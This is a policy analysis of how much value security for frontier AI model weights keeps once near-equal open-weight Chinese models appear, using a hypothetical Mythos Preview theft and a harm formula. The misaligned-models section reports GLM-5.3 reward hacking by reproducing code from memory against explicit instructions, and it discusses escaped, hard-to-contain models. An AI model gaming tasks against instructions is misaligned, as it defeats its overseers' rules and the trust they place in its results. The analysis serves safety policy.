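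OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open weights, but on August 17 its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In the week of Zhipu's announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### What 143 days were worth

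Criminals got a model of this kind on August 28. If a thief had stolen Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it was announced, and put it online at once, criminals would have had one 143 days sooner. That is roughly the most preparation time defenders in this field could have lost.

The figure depends on when the theft happens. Defenders would have lost only 31 days of their head start if the weights had leaked on July 28. They would have lost 185 days if the leak had come on February 24, when Anthropic's staff first had access to a version of the model, or somewhat less if that version was weaker. The count also rests on the assumption that GLM-5.3 is a full substitute for Mythos Preview. If it is slightly worse at hacking, part of the head start continued after August 28. But criminals could already get some of the same capabilities from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in June and July, so the advantage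 was shrinking before it ended.

If the weights had leaked in those months, Glasswing's members could still have used the model to search their code, but they would have lost their head start on repairs because criminals would have been searching the same code at the same time.

That order matters because finding a flaw makes no one safer until someone writes a repair and users install it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected Mythos to shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. She also predicted more attacks on known flaws that users had not yet repaired. A company such as Apple can send a repair to its customers within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install one, and some machines never get it. For the slowest users, 143 days may have been too short, and the 14 days that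 Zhipu allowed certainly were.

The time was also valuable only because people used it. If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away and told nobody, most defenders would have been little better prepared in August than in April. Weight security made a head start possible, and defenders used it to repair software through Glasswing. A company's security spending brings much less benefit if it guards a dangerous model without helping anyone prepare.

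### A test for what security still adds

The GLM-5.3 case suggests a way to judge the objection. For safety, the remaining value of security is the danger that a stolen model adds beyond the best free one, for as long as the stolen model stays ahead. In symbols, the harm prevented by stopping one theft is

∫₀ᵀ [S(t) − F(t)] dt

where S(t) is the expected harm per month at time t if thieves have the stolen model, F(t) is the expected harm if they have only the best free model, and T is the time at which a free model catches up. "Expected" means that a rare catastrophe counts in proportion to its probability.

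Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals would carry out ten serious attacks a month with the stolen model and four with the best free model. If an equal free model appears suddenly after five months, stopping the theft prevents 30 attacks. If free models instead improve steadily until they match the stolen model at five months, it prevents 15. In both cases, it prevents no attacks after the fifth month.

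The value of guarding weights therefore expires, as the objection says, but it is not necessarily small. A short lead can be worth a great deal if the guarded model is much more dangerous than the free one, or almost nothing if the free model was already good enough for what criminals wanted to do. The lag in months gives only T, so judging the value also requires some estimate of the harm.

Thieves also differ in their best alternative to stolen weights. A criminal may have a paid model with bypassed safeguards, while the Chinese government may have an unreleased Chinese model. The same stolen weights can therefore be worthless to Beijing but valuable to a criminal gang.

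A theft might even change T. If a laboratory distilled a stolen model and published the result, an equally capable free model might arrive sooner. The 143-day figure excludes this effect. Chinese laboratories would eventually release such a model anyway, so critics who treat its arrival as inevitable are partly right, but weight security is one of the things that affect when it arrives.

### Hacking after GLM-5.3

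Once GLM-5.3 was free, criminals had little to gain from stealing Mythos Preview. The two models' scores on ExploitBench differ by about three points, and GLM-5.3's safeguards are so weak that a stolen model without safeguards would not have been much easier to misuse. Stealing Mythos 5 would have added more, because it scored almost 24 points higher than GLM-5.3.

For safety purposes, a laboratory should concentrate its protection on its newest models and can worry less about each one as free models overtake it. UK AISI and Barry both found open models at least four months behind closed ones in hacking. As long as American laboratories keep improving and something like this lag continues, the problem will persist, because at least one closed model will always be more dangerous than any free one. Good security delays each new level of danger by several months, and defenders can use each delay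 as they used the one after April.

Whether the delays remain worthwhile depends on how quickly defenders can act. If AI helps them find flaws, repair them and update systems faster, a few months may be enough to close most of the flaws that the next free model could exploit. But the same few months will protect users less each time if repairs keep piling up faster than users install them. It is encouraging that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but repairing them is a lot of work.

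### Biological weapons

The test is harder to apply to biology because the harm is more uncertain and the public comparisons are less useful. CAISI's general assessments of Chinese models did not cover whether the models could help with weapons. GLM-5.2 scored 1.5 points below Mythos Preview on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. If an attacker needed only answers to such questions, a stolen American model would add almost nothing to a free Chinese one.

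A novice probably needs more than textbook knowledge, including guidance through weeks of practical work in which things go wrong for reasons no textbook mentions. That work resembles the long, unfamiliar tasks on which Chinese models are furthest behind, so a stolen American model could add much more than a 1.5-point difference suggests. If the stolen model also contains dangerous knowledge that its developer had relied on filters to block, a free model without that knowledge would be a poor substitute, even if it matched the American one on every public test. Guarding the American model would prevent less if the free model contains the same knowledge.

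A software company can repair a flaw and distribute the repair within days, whereas new vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect outbreaks early take years. A delay of 143 days would allow little of this preparation. But neither stolen nor free copies of a model can be recalled, and one successful biological attack might kill thousands of people or more. In the formula, even a small reduction in the monthly probability of such an attack can count for more than preventing many ordinary crimes. The safety case in biology therefore rests less on preparation than on keeping that probability low for as long as possible, and a single careless model release by any laboratory in the world could undermine it.

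### Unreleased models

Free Chinese models do least to weaken the case for guarding unreleased models, because nobody can download the equal of a model that is ahead of everything on the market. Stealing an unreleased model would also take away the advantage defenders had in April. A thief who took Mythos Preview in February could have spent the six weeks before its announcement searching for flaws, while Apple, Google and Microsoft did not yet know they needed to hurry.

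A thief who published the model would give it to every criminal but would also warn everybody. A spy agency that kept a stolen copy secret would attack fewer targets and choose them more carefully, and defenders would not know that anyone had such a tool. That danger would last until defenders had a comparable model and had finished using it to secure their systems, which could be long after a free one appeared.

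If defenders get access to a model only when the company announces it, a thief who stole it earlier could use it before they do. Giving trusted defenders access sooner shortens that period, but each new partner gives attackers another possible route to the model. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview in April got in through a contractor. A programme like Glasswing therefore needs better security than a model that stays with a handful of staff.

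### Misaligned models

A stolen misaligned model is dangerous because of its own goals as well as the thief's. GLM-5.3 is a small example of a free model that disobeys instructions. In one set of tests, Irregular explicitly forbade it to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking the task's rules. Anyone can now run this model, and Zhipu cannot correct the copies.

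Cheating in a test is very different from resisting shutdown, and closed models cheat too. A criminal who has GLM-5.3 may not need a second model of equal skill, but a second escaped model would still matter because each could cause its own harm. The danger also depends on whether people can contain the model, and defences that are good enough for GLM-5.3 might fail against a much more capable one. A free model of equal capability therefore reduces the value of guarding a misaligned model less than it reduces the value of guarding a hacking tool.

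Researchers can study the faults of free models such as GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, and they may learn to detect similar faults in stronger models. This is a reason to welcome the publication of models that are not very dangerous, but it does not justify being relaxed about losing control of the most capable ones.

### If Chinese laboratories publish less

These judgements assume that Chinese laboratories will continue to give away models close to their best. Zhipu's conduct in August is mixed evidence for that. It published GLM-5.3 despite its own warning and released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. But it also delayed the main model, restricted early access and chose a different licence for it. One observer quoted by Baptista and Chen took this as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". Beijing's move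 towards security reviews, which Cheung and Wang described, could lead to more such precautions.

Chinese companies still have a commercial reason to publish open models, because free models have won them users all over the world. A likely compromise is to publish later or to publish weaker models. The American government may also restrict open models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. American rules could make it harder for American companies to use Chinese models, but could not remove those models from servers in other countries.

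Even a delay in releasing Chinese weights would make guarding American weights more valuable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 129 days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, and Zhipu waited another 14 days to release its weights, making the gap 143 days. If Zhipu had waited 180 days instead, the gap would have been 309 days, and a thief who leaked Mythos Preview in April could have deprived defenders of more than twice as much time.

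If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing strong models and nobody else took their place, the best free model would hardly improve. People could go on training GLM-5.3 and build better software around it, but each new closed model would be further ahead of it. In the invented example, the difference of six attacks a month would last until defenders found some other protection, instead of disappearing after five months, and it would grow whenever an American laboratory made a more dangerous model. The hardest objection to the safety case would therefore be much weaker. The national-lead case would gain nothing, because the Chinese government could still use the models its laboratories no longer published.

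Criminals would then have a reason to steal from Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. They would need only one copy and could take it from whichever laboratory had the weakest security. If Zhipu kept a dangerous model closed but guarded it badly, SL4 security at Anthropic would not keep that level of ability out of criminals' hands. Americans who want dangerous weights guarded for safety would therefore have a strong interest in the security of Chinese laboratories, and might even want to help improve it.
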